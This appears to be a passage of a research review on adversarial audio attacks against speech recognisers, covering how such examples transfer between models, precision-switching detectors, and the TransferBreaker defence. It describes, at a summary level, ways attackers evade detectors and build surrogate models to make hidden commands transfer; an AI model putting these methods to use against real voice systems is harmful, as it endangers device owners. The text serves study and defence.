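Switching the CTC model to BF16 stopped 83 per cent of the attacks under the exact-match rule, although the WER shows that about three-quarters of the attacker's words were still transcribed correctly. Both can be true because a single wrong word makes a sentence fail the exact-match rule. The published percentages fit target sentences of about five words on average. If each of five words had an independent 6.4 per cent chance of being wrong, 28 per cent of the sentences would contain an error, which is what Pizarro and colleagues found at FP16. The same calculation for BF16 gives 77 per cent, a little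 below the observed 83.

Whisper's WER, by contrast, is higher than its share of wrong sentences, so failed sentences had, on average, about as many word errors as the target had words. Little of the target text was left in those transcripts. This may be because one early error can cause more errors in the rest of Whisper's transcript, but not in a CTC model's.

The protection from the change of format therefore depends on how the transcript is used. A device that accepts only an exact command would ignore most of the damaged CTC transcripts, but a person reading them, or software that guesses the intended meaning, would often still recover the attacker's message.

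Pizarro and colleagues suggest choosing the format at random for each recording. For the CTC model in the table, this stopped 39 per cent of the attacks from producing the exact sentence. But an attacker who can play the recording repeatedly will soon get the format the recording was made for. With three equally likely formats, the chance of missing that format five times in a row is about 13 per cent.

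### Detecting attacks by changing the format

The same effect can be used to detect attacks. Pizarro and colleagues run the recogniser at all three precisions, calculate the WER between each pair of transcripts, and average the three results. Suppose the recogniser outputs "unlock the back door" at FP32 and FP16 but "unlock the black door" at BF16. The FP32 and FP16 transcripts match, and the BF16 transcript differs from each of them by one word in four, so the score is (0 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.17. Genuine recordings mostly score close to zero, and the detector flags a recording whose score is too far from the genuine ones.

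The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With both types of attack in the test set, the scores were above 0.9 for the CTC and recurrent models, reaching 0.98, and between 0.75 and 0.86 for the Transformer and Whisper. DistriBlock, an earlier detector that measures the uncertainty in the recogniser's prediction of each token, did better on nearly every model, with scores from 0.94 to 0.99, but it needs the recogniser's internal probabilities as well as its transcripts.

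The detector works like MVP-EARS without the diversity. Its three recognisers share the same architecture, training data and learned parameters, and differ only in rounding. Yet for some models, disagreement between the three was enough to identify most attacks. A high detection rate in an experiment like Zeng and colleagues' therefore can't show that diversity protected the target, since the recognisers may disagree only because the adversarial example is fragile.

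An attacker who expects the detector can make a more robust example. Pizarro and colleagues attacked all three precisions jointly, using CTC models trained on German speech. Every example produced the exact target sentence, and the detector's AUROC fell to 0.47 or 0.48, no better than guessing.

The joint attack's perturbations were only a little louder than the ordinary attack's. Pizarro and colleagues measured segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which is averaged over short stretches of the recording. It fell from 19.0 to 18.0 dB for the model trained at FP32, from 19.7 to 17.4 dB at FP16 and from 20.0 to 18.8 dB at BF16. These drops mean the perturbations had roughly 25 to 70 per cent more power. The comparison isn't exact, because the joint attack ran for only 1,000 rounds and the ordinary one for 4,000. More rounds might have made the joint perturbations quieter.

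If the three precisions had failed along perpendicular directions, as in the simple example with two recognisers, a joint attack would have needed three times the power, or 4.8 dB more. The actual increase was smaller, which suggests that the three sets of successful perturbations overlap heavily, and that the ordinary attack stops just outside the shared region because its formula has no term that favours going further.

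Pizarro and colleagues did force the attack to use much louder noise by combining their method with DistriBlock. When the detector checked the recogniser's uncertainty at all three precisions, joint attacks had a segmental SNR between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, so the perturbation was about as powerful as the speech or somewhat weaker. The attack still reduced detection to roughly chance, but a listener would hear the noise. The attacker needed the extra noise to make the recogniser look confident at every precision. Removing the disagreement between transcripts had taken only a decibel or two.

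### Attacks on speech denoisers

Similar results exist for speech denoisers, which remove noise from audio. These results are only indirect evidence here because denoisers don't output text. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, added perturbations that listeners could barely detect and made four denoisers output unintelligible sound. An attack on one denoiser had almost no effect on the other three.

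They also tested three published versions of one denoiser, Demucs. Attacks on one version did not transfer to the others. To make transfer easier, the researchers allowed louder perturbations, computed them against two versions together and tested them on the third. The speech it produced got slightly worse but stayed intelligible. The effect was larger when there was more background noise and echo.

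These attacks were untargeted, so the difficulty of producing an exact sentence can't explain their failure. Schwarzer and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier finding by Dong and colleagues that audible perturbations did transfer between denoisers.

### Why faint examples break

A common explanation for these failures uses the decision boundary, the line in the space of possible recordings where a recogniser's output changes from one transcript to another. Let m be the recogniser's score for the attacker's transcript minus its score for the best alternative. The attack succeeds if m is above zero. Retraining the recogniser or changing its number format shifts m by Δ, and the attack still works only if m + Δ is above zero.

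An attack that searches for the faintest perturbation that works ends with m barely above zero, so even a small negative Δ breaks it. Genuine speech is usually much further from a boundary, which would explain why the same change of format barely affects ordinary transcripts. For a long target sentence, the recogniser has to make many choices in the attacker's favour, and the example fails the exact-match test if any one of them changes. This also explains why CommanderSong's examples failed after Zeng and colleagues changed one setting in Kaldi, provided the modified version still worked properly.

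If this is right, louder perturbations should survive better. In Abdullah and colleagues' easy test they did, with 40 per cent surviving compared with 6.5 per cent of the quieter ones. Pizarro and colleagues' tables also support this, though they don't discuss it. They attacked each of 12 English models with Carlini and Wagner's method and with a psychoacoustic one that hides the perturbation behind louder sounds. For each model, one method's perturbations were louder than the other's, as measured by segmental SNR. Each model was also run at the two precisions it was not attacked at, and in 21 of these 24 comparisons the louder version produced the exact target more often. On the Transformer trained at FP32, for example, the psychoacoustic perturbations were 3.6 dB louder, and only 7 per cent of those examples failed at FP16, compared with 35 per cent of the Carlini and Wagner examples. The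 two methods differ in more than loudness, so this isn't a controlled test. The pattern also doesn't hold between models, since the recurrent models needed the loudest perturbations and were still among the most sensitive to a change of format.

Chen and colleagues responded to the seed experiments in 2021. They suspected that the examples had been fitted too closely to one network, and argued that how robust an example is may matter more than how similar the models are. They attacked DeepSpeech v0.1.0 with the same gradient method but added a noise model to make the examples more robust. For five of their ten target phrases, they obtained examples that transferred to at least one other recogniser.

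The results varied widely by phrase. Of 141 examples for "where is my car", 140 also worked on DeepSpeech v0.2.0 and v0.3.0. For "how is the weather", 13 of 78 worked on v0.2.0 and 12 on v0.3.0. None of the 92 examples for "turn off the light" worked on either version, but 87 of them worked on Microsoft's separately built speech service. An example can therefore fail on a closely related system but work on a separately built one, which is hard to explain if similarity between systems determines whether examples transfer.

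Chen and colleagues used a generous test, counting an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or Microsoft's five most likely. That doesn't explain why their results differ from the seed experiments, where the phrase was missing even from the top ten. The perturbations were also loud, with an SNR between about 4 and 12 dB. All the examples for a phrase came from successive rounds of one attack on one clip of a song, so the 140 successes are closer to one independent success than to 140.

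They also noticed that the letters of the target phrase fell at unnatural times. CTC lets the optimiser put each letter wherever is easiest, so an attack might squeeze "weather" into about 120 milliseconds, faster than a person could say it. A recogniser that aligns letters and sound differently might not recognise the word. Chen and colleagues found that two-second clips worked better than other lengths and suggest that timing affects transfer, but they did not test timing separately.

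The boundary explanation fits the PGD examples less well. The attacked network gave those phrases a probability above 0.9, so m was comfortably above zero, yet none of them transferred. Schwarzer and colleagues' attacks also kept increasing the damage for as long as they ran. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of transfer comes from an inherent property of speech recognisers rather than from the attack. Another possibility is that Δ is small for a change of format but large for a retrained network. Two copies may produce similar transcripts of real speech, which both were trained on, but respond quite differently to a pattern that never occurs in it. High confidence in one copy would then be little guide to the other's output. To transfer, an example would have to exploit something both copies had learned, and making it survive noise may favour such patterns.

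Attacks that use faint perturbations aren't necessarily fragile either. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) kept untargeted perturbations to an SNR of at least 27 dB. Perturbations made on published base models still raised the average WER of fine-tuned versions of those models from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent.

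## When do related models share the same weakness?

The retrained versions of DeepSpeech shared a design and a training set, but each was trained from random initial parameters. Nafez and colleagues' fine-tuned models started with the parameters of a public base model, which training then adjusted. Many recognisers also start from pretrained parameters, including those built on Whisper's encoder.

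Recognisers can also be related without inheriting anything from each other, if different teams pretrained them in similar ways on similar audio. *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes two such models. During pretraining, wav2vec 2.0 hides parts of its own representation of a recording and learns to tell the true content from wrong candidates. HuBERT also hides parts of the recording, but learns to predict which cluster of similar sounds each hidden part belongs to. Neither task needs a transcript, and to do well at either, a network has to learn a great deal about how speech sounds fit together.

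Olivier and colleagues suggest that self-supervised pretraining gives separately pretrained models common features, meaning patterns in the sound that the networks respond to. Some of these patterns may be too faint or strange for a listener to notice. A network that learns only from transcripts can do its task using only some of the available patterns, and two training runs may select different ones. Self-supervised pretraining is a harder task that rewards learning more of them, so two pretrained networks are more likely to have many in common. If an attacker creates an artificial version of a shared pattern, both networks will react to it. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the researchers' experiments do show that pretrained recognisers behave differently from the rest.

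### Targeted attacks on pretrained recognisers

Until 2022, the evidence suggested that an attacker needed white-box access to make a recogniser output chosen words. Olivier and colleagues attacked 85 recordings at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. They computed the perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together and used a third self-supervised model, Data2Vec, to decide when to stop. Then they tested the altered recordings on other recognisers.

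Targeted success was between 50 and 81 per cent on six models pretrained on similar data, about 20 per cent on two models pretrained on other data, and 6 to 8 per cent on four models without self-supervised pretraining. These figures include partial credit for each correct word, so 81 per cent means that roughly four-fifths of the attacker's words were transcribed on average. In the seed experiments, only complete phrases counted, which partly explains the contrast with their result of zero. But scoring can't explain the gap between the three groups here, because Olivier and colleagues scored them all the same way.

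The perturbations were also much fainter than those of Chen and colleagues, whose targeted examples needed an SNR of 4 to 12 dB to transfer. Similar pretraining apparently helped transfer more than making the perturbations much louder.

The three groups differed in more than pretraining, so Olivier and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained the wav2vec 2.0 architecture on transcribed speech alone, without pretraining, and used pretrained and unpretrained versions as both surrogates and targets. Targeted attacks transferred well only when both models had pretraining. The unpretrained versions made more errors on ordinary speech, which might have affected the result, so the researchers added pretrained models that had learned to transcribe from only one or ten hours of speech and were also inaccurate.

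The caption and header of the paper's results table disagree about whether the rows or the columns list the surrogates, though the discussion in the text fits the columns. The main finding holds either way, because it applies to both surrogates and targets. A secondary finding, that the models with one or ten hours of transcribed speech made poor surrogates, depends on which reading is correct.

In 2022 Olivier and colleagues called self-supervised learning the main cause of transfer. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, a workshop version from 2023, calls it "a major cause", which fits the results better. The two models pretrained on other data also used self-supervised learning, yet only about a fifth of the attacker's words appeared in their transcripts. The pretraining audio may explain this, but no experiment changed the audio alone.

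### Same parameters or similar training?

Wu and colleagues had already run an experiment that helps separate the effects of inherited parameters from those of similar pretraining. They took a pretrained network, froze its parameters and trained a small recogniser on its output. The attacker could see the pretrained network but not the recogniser. Within a fixed limit on the change to each sample, the attacker altered the recording to push the network's internal features as far as possible from their original values.

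They attacked 100 recordings that the recognisers transcribed perfectly, and repeated the experiment three times. The table gives the average WER.

| Source of the perturbation | Recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0 | Recogniser built on HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Computed on the same pretrained network | 19.2% | 26.8% |
| Computed on the other pretrained network | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Random noise at the same level | 0.5% | 0.05% |

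An attacker with the exact pretrained parameters did three to fourteen times as much damage as one with the other network. Neither attacker knew anything about the rest of the recogniser. Attacks made with the other network still did much more damage than random noise, so wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT shared some weakness without sharing parameters.

The attack also affected tasks other than transcription. Wu and colleagues built other systems on the same frozen wav2vec 2.0 network, and perturbations made in the same way reduced accuracy from 100 to 56 per cent at identifying what a speaker wanted, and from 100 to 81 per cent at identifying the speaker. These systems all use the network's representation of the sound, so damage to that representation is passed on to each of them.

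Perturbations from HuBERT harmed wav2vec 2.0 more than perturbations from wav2vec 2.0 harmed HuBERT. A single measure of how closely two models are related therefore couldn't predict how well perturbations transfer in both directions.

### From a public model to a private one

Wu and colleagues froze the pretrained network, so the attacker had an exact copy of it. Companies usually adjust the inherited parameters as well and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues tested whether this protects the companies' models.

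The experiment used four public base models: two sizes of Whisper, a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 53 languages, and MMS-1B, a billion-parameter model from a family that covers more than 1,000 languages. Fine-tuning each one separately on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic speech produced twelve private recognisers. The attacker could compute gradients on the base model but could not query the private one. The attack was untargeted and took 50 steps, each meant to increase the base model's loss on the correct transcript.

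WER under attack averaged 92.6 per cent, ranging from 68 per cent for the larger Whisper model in Polish to 110 per cent for the smaller one in Arabic. Noise alone doesn't explain the increase. In a separate test on three of the Polish recognisers, Nafez and colleagues mixed in a babble of voices with about 16 times the power of the adversarial perturbation. The babble raised WER by 3 to 10 percentage points, compared with about 75 for the perturbation.

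Fine-tuning gave some protection. On the same recordings, the base models had an average WER of about 136 per cent. WER can exaggerate the damage, because a CTC model can break one word into several fragments that each count as an error. The character error rate, which counts wrong letters rather than wrong words, averaged 48 per cent on the fine-tuned models and 75 per cent on the base models. Even 48 per cent is enough to make most transcripts useless, though some traces of the original sentence remained.

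Whisper's errors can be harder to spot. In one example, the speaker says in Portuguese that a train arrived ten minutes late, and Whisper outputs a credit for a subtitling community and a message thanking the audience for watching. The text is fluent, so a reader who hasn't heard the recording would have little reason to suspect an error.

A base model can pass on a weakness to its fine-tuned versions without self-supervised pretraining. OpenAI trained Whisper on recordings with transcripts instead, but its fine-tuned versions still had an average WER of about 88 per cent under attack, compared with 97 per cent for those of wav2vec 2.0 and MMS. Self-supervised pretraining may matter more for transfer between models that have no parameters in common.

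Because 30 hours of speech is a small amount, Nafez and colleagues tested whether more training would remove the weakness. They fine-tuned Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on 1,000 hours of recordings from the Polish parliament, saving the models after 30 hours and then every 100 hours. The transcripts of ordinary speech kept improving, but WER under attack fell by only 4 or 5 percentage points between 30 and 1,000 hours and remained at about 82 per cent.

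This rules out a simple lack of data as the explanation, at least for these two models. More fine-tuning might still help, because the models went through the recordings only once, and a model that already transcribes Polish fairly well may need to change its parameters very little. How far the parameters moved may be a better guide to transfer than the number of hours, but Nafez and colleagues did not report it.

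### Why the perturbation carries over

Nafez and colleagues explain the transfer with a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight-line function of small changes to the recording. Let g be the gradient of the base model's loss and h the gradient of the fine-tuned model's loss, with one entry for each audio sample. A small perturbation δ raises the base model's loss by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

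If no sample may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by changing every sample by the full ε, upwards where g is positive and downwards where it is negative. The same perturbation then changes the fine-tuned model's loss by about

ε · [h₁·sign(g₁) + h₂·sign(g₂) + … + hₙ·sign(gₙ)].

Each sample where g and h have the same sign adds to the loss, and each sample where their signs differ subtracts from it. An attacker with white-box access to the fine-tuned model could use the signs of h instead, so every sample would add to the loss. Dividing the change in loss from using g's signs by the change from using h's signs gives the share of white-box strength that remains after the transfer. If all the entries of h were the same size and the signs agreed at 60 per cent of the samples, the share would be 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 per cent.

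If two gradients were unrelated, their signs would agree about half the time and the effects would almost cancel. A one-second recording has 16,000 samples, so chance would rarely produce a share above 2 per cent. Random noise at the same level does so little harm for the same reason.

Before fine-tuning begins, the base model and its copy are identical, so their gradients, g and h, are equal and the whole effect of an adversarial recording carries over from one to the other. Each training step then moves h a little further from g. Two networks trained from scratch don't share a starting point, so their gradients will agree only to the extent that the networks happened to learn similar things.

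The account is plausible, but Nafez and colleagues did not report measuring the overlap between the two gradients. Their 50-step attack also recalculates the gradient at each step, so it can use curves in the loss that a straight-line approximation leaves out. They justify the approximation by citing earlier work in which first-order effects explained much of the observed vulnerability. Their defence provides a better argument, because they designed it to reduce the overlap and it did reduce transfer.

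### Removing the inherited weakness

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer computes perturbations on the model during training and teaches it to transcribe the perturbed recordings correctly. In the approximation, this tries to make all of h smaller. Nafez and colleagues argue that the developer of a private model should only need to make h small in the direction that g gives the attacker, since the attacker has only the base model.

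The first part of their method, TransferBreaker, therefore computes the perturbations on the frozen base model and trains the fine-tuned model to resist them. For the smaller Whisper model in Polish, this reduced WER under attack from 86.7 to 22.4 per cent. Standard adversarial training reduced it only to 44.0 per cent, and doubling the number of training passes lowered it to 41.5 per cent.

But the model was still easy to fool with attacks that used its own gradient. With this first part of the defence in place, the Polish Whisper model had a WER of 65.8 per cent under a white-box attack. Training had left the model with weaknesses that it largely did not share with its base model.

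A second part applies to the encoder, which turns sound into internal features. It penalises the squared distance between the fine-tuned model's features for a perturbed recording and the base model's features for the clean one, which encourages the fine-tuned model to represent the two recordings in nearly the same way. Because the base model is fixed, giving every recording the same features would not minimise the penalty. Adding this penalty to the first part lowered WER in the same test from 22.4 to 19.5 per cent.

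The third part prepares the model for attackers who have a model more similar to it than the public base model is. It computes perturbations by combining gradients from the base model and the model being trained. The first steps rely mainly on the base model, and later steps give the other model more weight until both count equally. The perturbations therefore tend to exploit weaknesses that both models share. Training uses a random mix of these perturbations and ones computed from the base model alone.

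With all three parts, average WER under attack was 27.8 per cent across the twelve recognisers, compared with 42.8 per cent for standard adversarial training and 92.6 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. On clean recordings it was 18.9 per cent, 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Training also took longer, with one pass through the Polish data taking 5.2 hours instead of 25 minutes for Whisper, but the finished model runs at its normal speed.

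Nafez and colleagues tried several stronger attacks on the defended models, including some other researchers had designed to improve transfer. None raised WER more than about 4 percentage points above the level their own attack produced. Running the audio through a denoiser first was a much weaker defence and left the Polish Whisper model with a WER of 64.2 per cent.

### An attacker who copies the defence

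A company's training method may become known even if its model stays private. Nafez and colleagues imagined an attacker who applies TransferBreaker to the public base model and uses the result as a surrogate. Without the company's recordings, the attacker trains the surrogate on audiobooks, whereas the company trained its private model on sentences that volunteers read aloud.

Another test used a surrogate trained on the same recordings as the target, with only the random seed changed. The table gives the word error rate of recognisers with the full defence.

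| Model used to compute the attack | Whisper, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| Public base model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Surrogate, different recordings | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Surrogate, same recordings, different seed | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

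On average, attacks built on the base model did about a fifth as much damage as a white-box attack, measured by the increase in word error rate (WER) over clean speech. Attacks built on a surrogate trained on different recordings did about two-thirds as much, and those built on a surrogate that differed only in its random seed did almost four-fifths as much. An attacker who repeats the defence to train a surrogate can therefore regain much of the attack strength that the defence removed.

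Using the company's recordings instead of audiobooks added only about 4 or 5 percentage points, far less than applying the same defence to the same base model had added. Keeping training data secret therefore gave little protection against this attack.

The third part of the defence matters most here. Without it, attacks from the surrogate trained on audiobooks gave the Polish Whisper model a WER of 56.6 per cent, compared with 44.1 per cent for the full method. But leaving it out worked better against attacks from the public base model, with a WER of 19.5 per cent compared with 24.2 per cent, so the developer's choice depends on which attacker is more likely.

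Against these surrogates, TransferBreaker was hardly better than standard adversarial training, with an average WER of 43.1 per cent compared with 45.0. Nafez and colleagues reported no error bars because repeating the training would have required too many resources, so the two-point gap could be due to chance. TransferBreaker's advantage over standard training against the public base model is much less likely to be due to chance, because it averaged 15 points and held for all twelve recognisers.

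### Why the retrained copies behaved differently

Changing only the seed prevented all targeted transfer between copies of DeepSpeech, but it left most of the attack's effect intact between copies made with TransferBreaker. The two experiments differed in at least three other ways that could explain the different results.

The copies in the second experiment inherited learned parameters, while those in the first began with random ones. Even the DeepSpeech copies that used the same seed had no learned features in common at the start, and they could diverge during two days of training. Wu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of inheritance. They kept the goal, the attack method and the target fixed and changed only the network on which they computed the perturbation. Having the exact pretrained parameters made a large difference, but the alternative network also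 had a different pretraining task, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the parameters from that of the task. Nafez and colleagues did not test attacks from one base model on the descendants of another, or on a recogniser of the same design trained from scratch, so their results can't show how much of the transfer depends on inheritance.

Olivier and colleagues better isolated the effect of pretraining by removing it while keeping the architecture fixed, after which targeted attacks largely stopped transferring. Their result also shows that models can share a weakness without inheriting it, since wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learned their parameters separately.

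The attacks also had different goals. The DeepSpeech attacks had to produce a complete chosen phrase, whereas any error counted in the TransferBreaker experiments. Nafez and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, and the seed experiments didn't include a measure of how badly the other copies mistranscribed the recordings, so we can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of inheritance in these results. But an easier goal can't fully explain transfer between related models, because Olivier and colleagues achieved a good deal of it when the attack had to produce chosen words.

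Finally, many of the DeepSpeech examples only just worked on the model they were made for, while Nafez and colleagues used the whole permitted perturbation to do as much damage as possible. The seed experiments tested this difference separately. Loud examples transferred more often than faint ones when the target was a near-miss, but neither kind transferred with ordinary commands. A stronger attack seems to help when two models already share a weakness, but it did not create a shared weakness between networks trained from scratch.

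A direct test would compare two pairs of models with the same architecture, one pair trained from scratch and the other fine-tuned from the same base model, with only the seed differing within each pair. Researchers could then run targeted and untargeted attacks on both pairs at the same SNR and score them the same way. The evidence for inherited weakness is strong, but none of these studies included this test, so it is still unknown how large the effect is compared with those of the attacker's goal and the strength of the attack.

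## Which differences matter most between separately built recognisers?

Separately built recognisers can differ in their audio features, networks, output methods and training recordings. Someone adding a second recogniser as a safeguard would want to know which of these differences to look for. This is hard to tell by comparing finished products, because they usually differ in all of these ways at once. Several researchers have therefore changed one part at a time, or at least kept the training data the same.

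### Rebuilding a small recogniser one part at a time

After the seed experiments on DeepSpeech, three of the same researchers looked for the parts of a recogniser that prevent targeted transfer. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) first altered DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at zero whatever they changed. They attributed this to the size of the network and its training data, so they built a much simpler recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, that recognised only the spoken digits one to nine. Like DeepSpeech, it computed MFCCs, passed them through a recurrent network and labelled each frame with a character.

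The researchers trained five copies of a recogniser with the same data, settings and seed. They attacked each copy, using every digit as a target, and played the results to the other four. They kept only examples to which the attacked copy gave a probability above 0.99. This left 4,050 examples, but they saved each attack at up to ten stages, so there were nearer 400 separate attacks.

On average, 42 per cent of the examples transferred. The researchers then changed one part of the recogniser, trained five new copies and repeated the test.

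| Version of the digit recogniser | Targeted transfer between copies |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Pictures of digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

The output type had the largest effect. When a network labels every frame, a few labels the attacker didn't intend can stop it from outputting the attacker's word. When a network gives one label for the whole recording, the attacker has only one decision to change.

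The convolutional layer that replaced the recurrent one had about as many parameters but processed only a limited stretch of sound at a time. Abdullah and colleagues didn't test why the replacement helped the attack so much. One plausible reason is that small differences between two copies build up in a recurrent layer's running state, so their responses diverge as the recording goes on.

MFCCs had a smaller effect. Transfer was lower with them than when each copy learned its own features, which is surprising because the MFCC formula is the same in every copy and might be expected to make the copies fail alike. The researchers attribute this to the fixed filters, which smooth the features and remove fine spectral detail, leaving less for a perturbation to exploit.

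A larger vocabulary gives each copy more possible wrong answers. If a perturbation pushed another copy to a random wrong digit, that digit would be the attacker's one time in eight. With 30 words, the chance would be one in 29. The copies also agreed slightly less often on ordinary recordings with the larger vocabulary, 87 per cent of the time compared with 92 for digits, but Abdullah and colleagues reasonably doubt that this five-point difference could account for a drop of more than twenty points in transfer.

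Longer sequences may transfer less often mainly because every word in them has to transfer. If each digit has a 0.42 probability of transferring, independently of the others, the probability that all four transfer is 0.42⁴, or about 3 per cent. The measured rate was 4 per cent. With the larger vocabulary, the rate per word was 19 per cent, so the same calculation gives a five-word command about one chance in 4,000. Long commands would therefore rarely transfer whole, even if two recognisers shared many weaknesses on single words.

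The test with pictures is harder to interpret. The researchers unrolled each picture, row by row, into a list of 16,384 numbers and fed it to a pipeline designed for sound, so pixels that touch vertically ended up 128 places apart. The lower transfer rate for pictures shows that the kind of input matters to this pipeline. It can't help explain why attacks on speech transfer less than attacks on images, because here the attacks on sound transferred better.

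### What the six factors leave out

In every row of the table, the attacked copy and the tested copy have the same design. Abdullah and colleagues never attacked a recogniser that uses MFCCs and tested the resulting recording on one that doesn't, or attacked a recurrent network and tested the recording on a convolutional one. They identified designs whose copies resist each other's attacks, but they didn't measure how much protection comes from pairing two different designs, which is what the buyer of a second recogniser wants to know.

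They predicted that real recognisers would continue to resist targeted transfer, because any useful system needs a large vocabulary and has to output sequences. Olivier and colleagues' results from the same year are a strong counterexample. Their targeted attacks still transferred, even though they used whole sentences and pretrained networks hundreds of times larger than the digit recogniser. Size, vocabulary and sequence length evidently don't prevent transfer when the two models have learned similar things.

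Removing the parts that hinder transfer isn't enough to cause it either. The wav2vec 2.0 architecture has no MFCCs and no recurrent layer in its main network, but targeted attacks between versions of it largely failed without self-supervised pretraining. So the six factors probably affect how easily a shared weakness produces a complete wrong command, while training has more to do with whether the recognisers share a weakness.

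### Different architectures, same training data

In the earlier *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) trained two quite different recognisers on the full 960 hours of LibriSpeech. One was DeepSpeech 2, a recurrent CTC model, and the other was a Transformer encoder-decoder built with the Espresso toolkit. The researchers then attacked the first 100 recordings in the clean test set.

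The study's strongest attack tried to make a recogniser output a chosen sentence and hid the perturbation behind louder sounds. The word error rate against the attacker's sentence was only 4 to 5 per cent on the targeted model. On the other model it was about 100 per cent, whichever of the two was targeted, so that model transcribed almost none of the attacker's sentence.

Perturbations made on the Transformer caused many more errors in DeepSpeech 2's transcription of the speaker's own words than the reverse. They raised DeepSpeech 2's WER from 10.9 to 81.2 per cent, while those made on DeepSpeech 2 raised the Transformer's from 4.4 to 17.9 per cent. But the attack on the Transformer started with a limit on perturbation size 75 times as high, because lower limits didn't reliably force the chosen sentence. Żelasko and colleagues point out that loudness alone could explain the damage to DeepSpeech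 2.

Weaker attacks that hold the perturbation to the same low limit for both models make a fairer comparison. Seven steps of projected gradient descent raised DeepSpeech 2's WER to 46.4 per cent when computed on DeepSpeech 2 itself and to 13.7 per cent when computed on the Transformer. The attack hardly worked on the Transformer, whose WER was about 8 per cent whichever model the attacker used, so the matching rates are weak evidence that attacks transfer fully from DeepSpeech 2 to the Transformer.

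The targeted attacks failed to transfer even though the recognisers shared training data, so sharing the data doesn't produce transfer. But the result can't show that the different architectures prevented it, because targeted attacks had also failed between copies of DeepSpeech with the same architecture.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, compared more designs, again trained on LibriSpeech. They used one recurrent encoder-decoder, one Transformer encoder-decoder and several wav2vec 2.0 models. They also used the encoder from each of the first two on its own, with CTC, to transcribe speech. This gave them pairs of recognisers with the same encoder parameters but different output methods.

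The table shows their transfer tests. A high figure means that an untargeted attack succeeded, while a low figure means that a targeted attack did. All the untargeted perturbations had an SNR limit of 25 dB.

| Attacked model | Tested model | Untargeted: WER against the speaker's words | Targeted: WER against the attacker's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder, same encoder | 121% | 86% |
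| Recurrent CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 34% | 108% |
| Transformer CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | wav2vec 2.0 large | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base | 37% | 63% |

The first pair comes closest to isolating the output method. With the encoder held fixed, switching from CTC to an encoder-decoder gave no protection against untargeted attacks, though it blocked most of the attacker's chosen words. As with the systems that Wu and colleagues built on one frozen network, damage to the shared features carried through to the output.

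The next two pairs share no parameters, and untargeted damage was much smaller, although 34 per cent is still far above the Transformer's 4 per cent on clean speech. Olivier and Raj didn't report the effect of random noise at 25 dB, so part of the 14 per cent in the other direction may not be due to transfer.

Their white-box results support the idea that recurrence makes it harder to force a recogniser to output chosen words. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every recording against the Transformer CTC model, at an average SNR of 40 dB. Against the recurrent CTC model it succeeded on 91 per cent, at 23 dB, which means the perturbation had about fifty times as much power. The recurrent encoder-decoder was even harder to attack. But the recurrent models did worse than the Transformers against untargeted attacks, so neither design is more robust to both kinds of attack.

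The wav2vec 2.0 models fit the general pattern for pretrained models. The large and base versions differ in size and started from different parameters, yet attacks on the large one put more than a third of the attacker's words into the base one's transcripts. Transfer also depended on the attack method. When Olivier and Raj attacked only the pretrained base network's internal features, without using any transcript, perturbations at 20 dB gave two fine-tuned versions of that network word error rates of 82 and 96 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the large model.

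### Does a robust perturbation matter more than a similar model?

Chen and colleagues would object to ranking the differences at all, because five of their ten noise-resistant commands transferred from DeepSpeech largely regardless of how similar the models were.

They also tried a hybrid system, a Kaldi model, as the surrogate. Using code from an attack called Devil's Whisper, they needed only 100 rounds to make recordings of "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house" that both Google's and Microsoft's services accepted. Devil's Whisper can also use a small local model trained to imitate the target service, so the recordings may have exploited more than Kaldi's weaknesses.

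Even the two ways of reaching Microsoft's service gave different results. Of 69 recordings with the hidden command "open the website", 30 worked through the programming interface and 3 through the web page. Of 92 recordings with "turn off the light", 87 worked through the programming interface and 69 through the web page. Either the two routes processed the audio differently or they led to different versions of the recogniser, so the product's name was little help in predicting whether a recording would work.

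For the five commands that didn't transfer, DeepSpeech itself produced only part of the command, such as "to my home" instead of "navigate to my home", and Chen and colleagues didn't pursue them. The five-out-of-ten result therefore reflects both the difficulty of making an adversarial example and the difficulty of transferring it.

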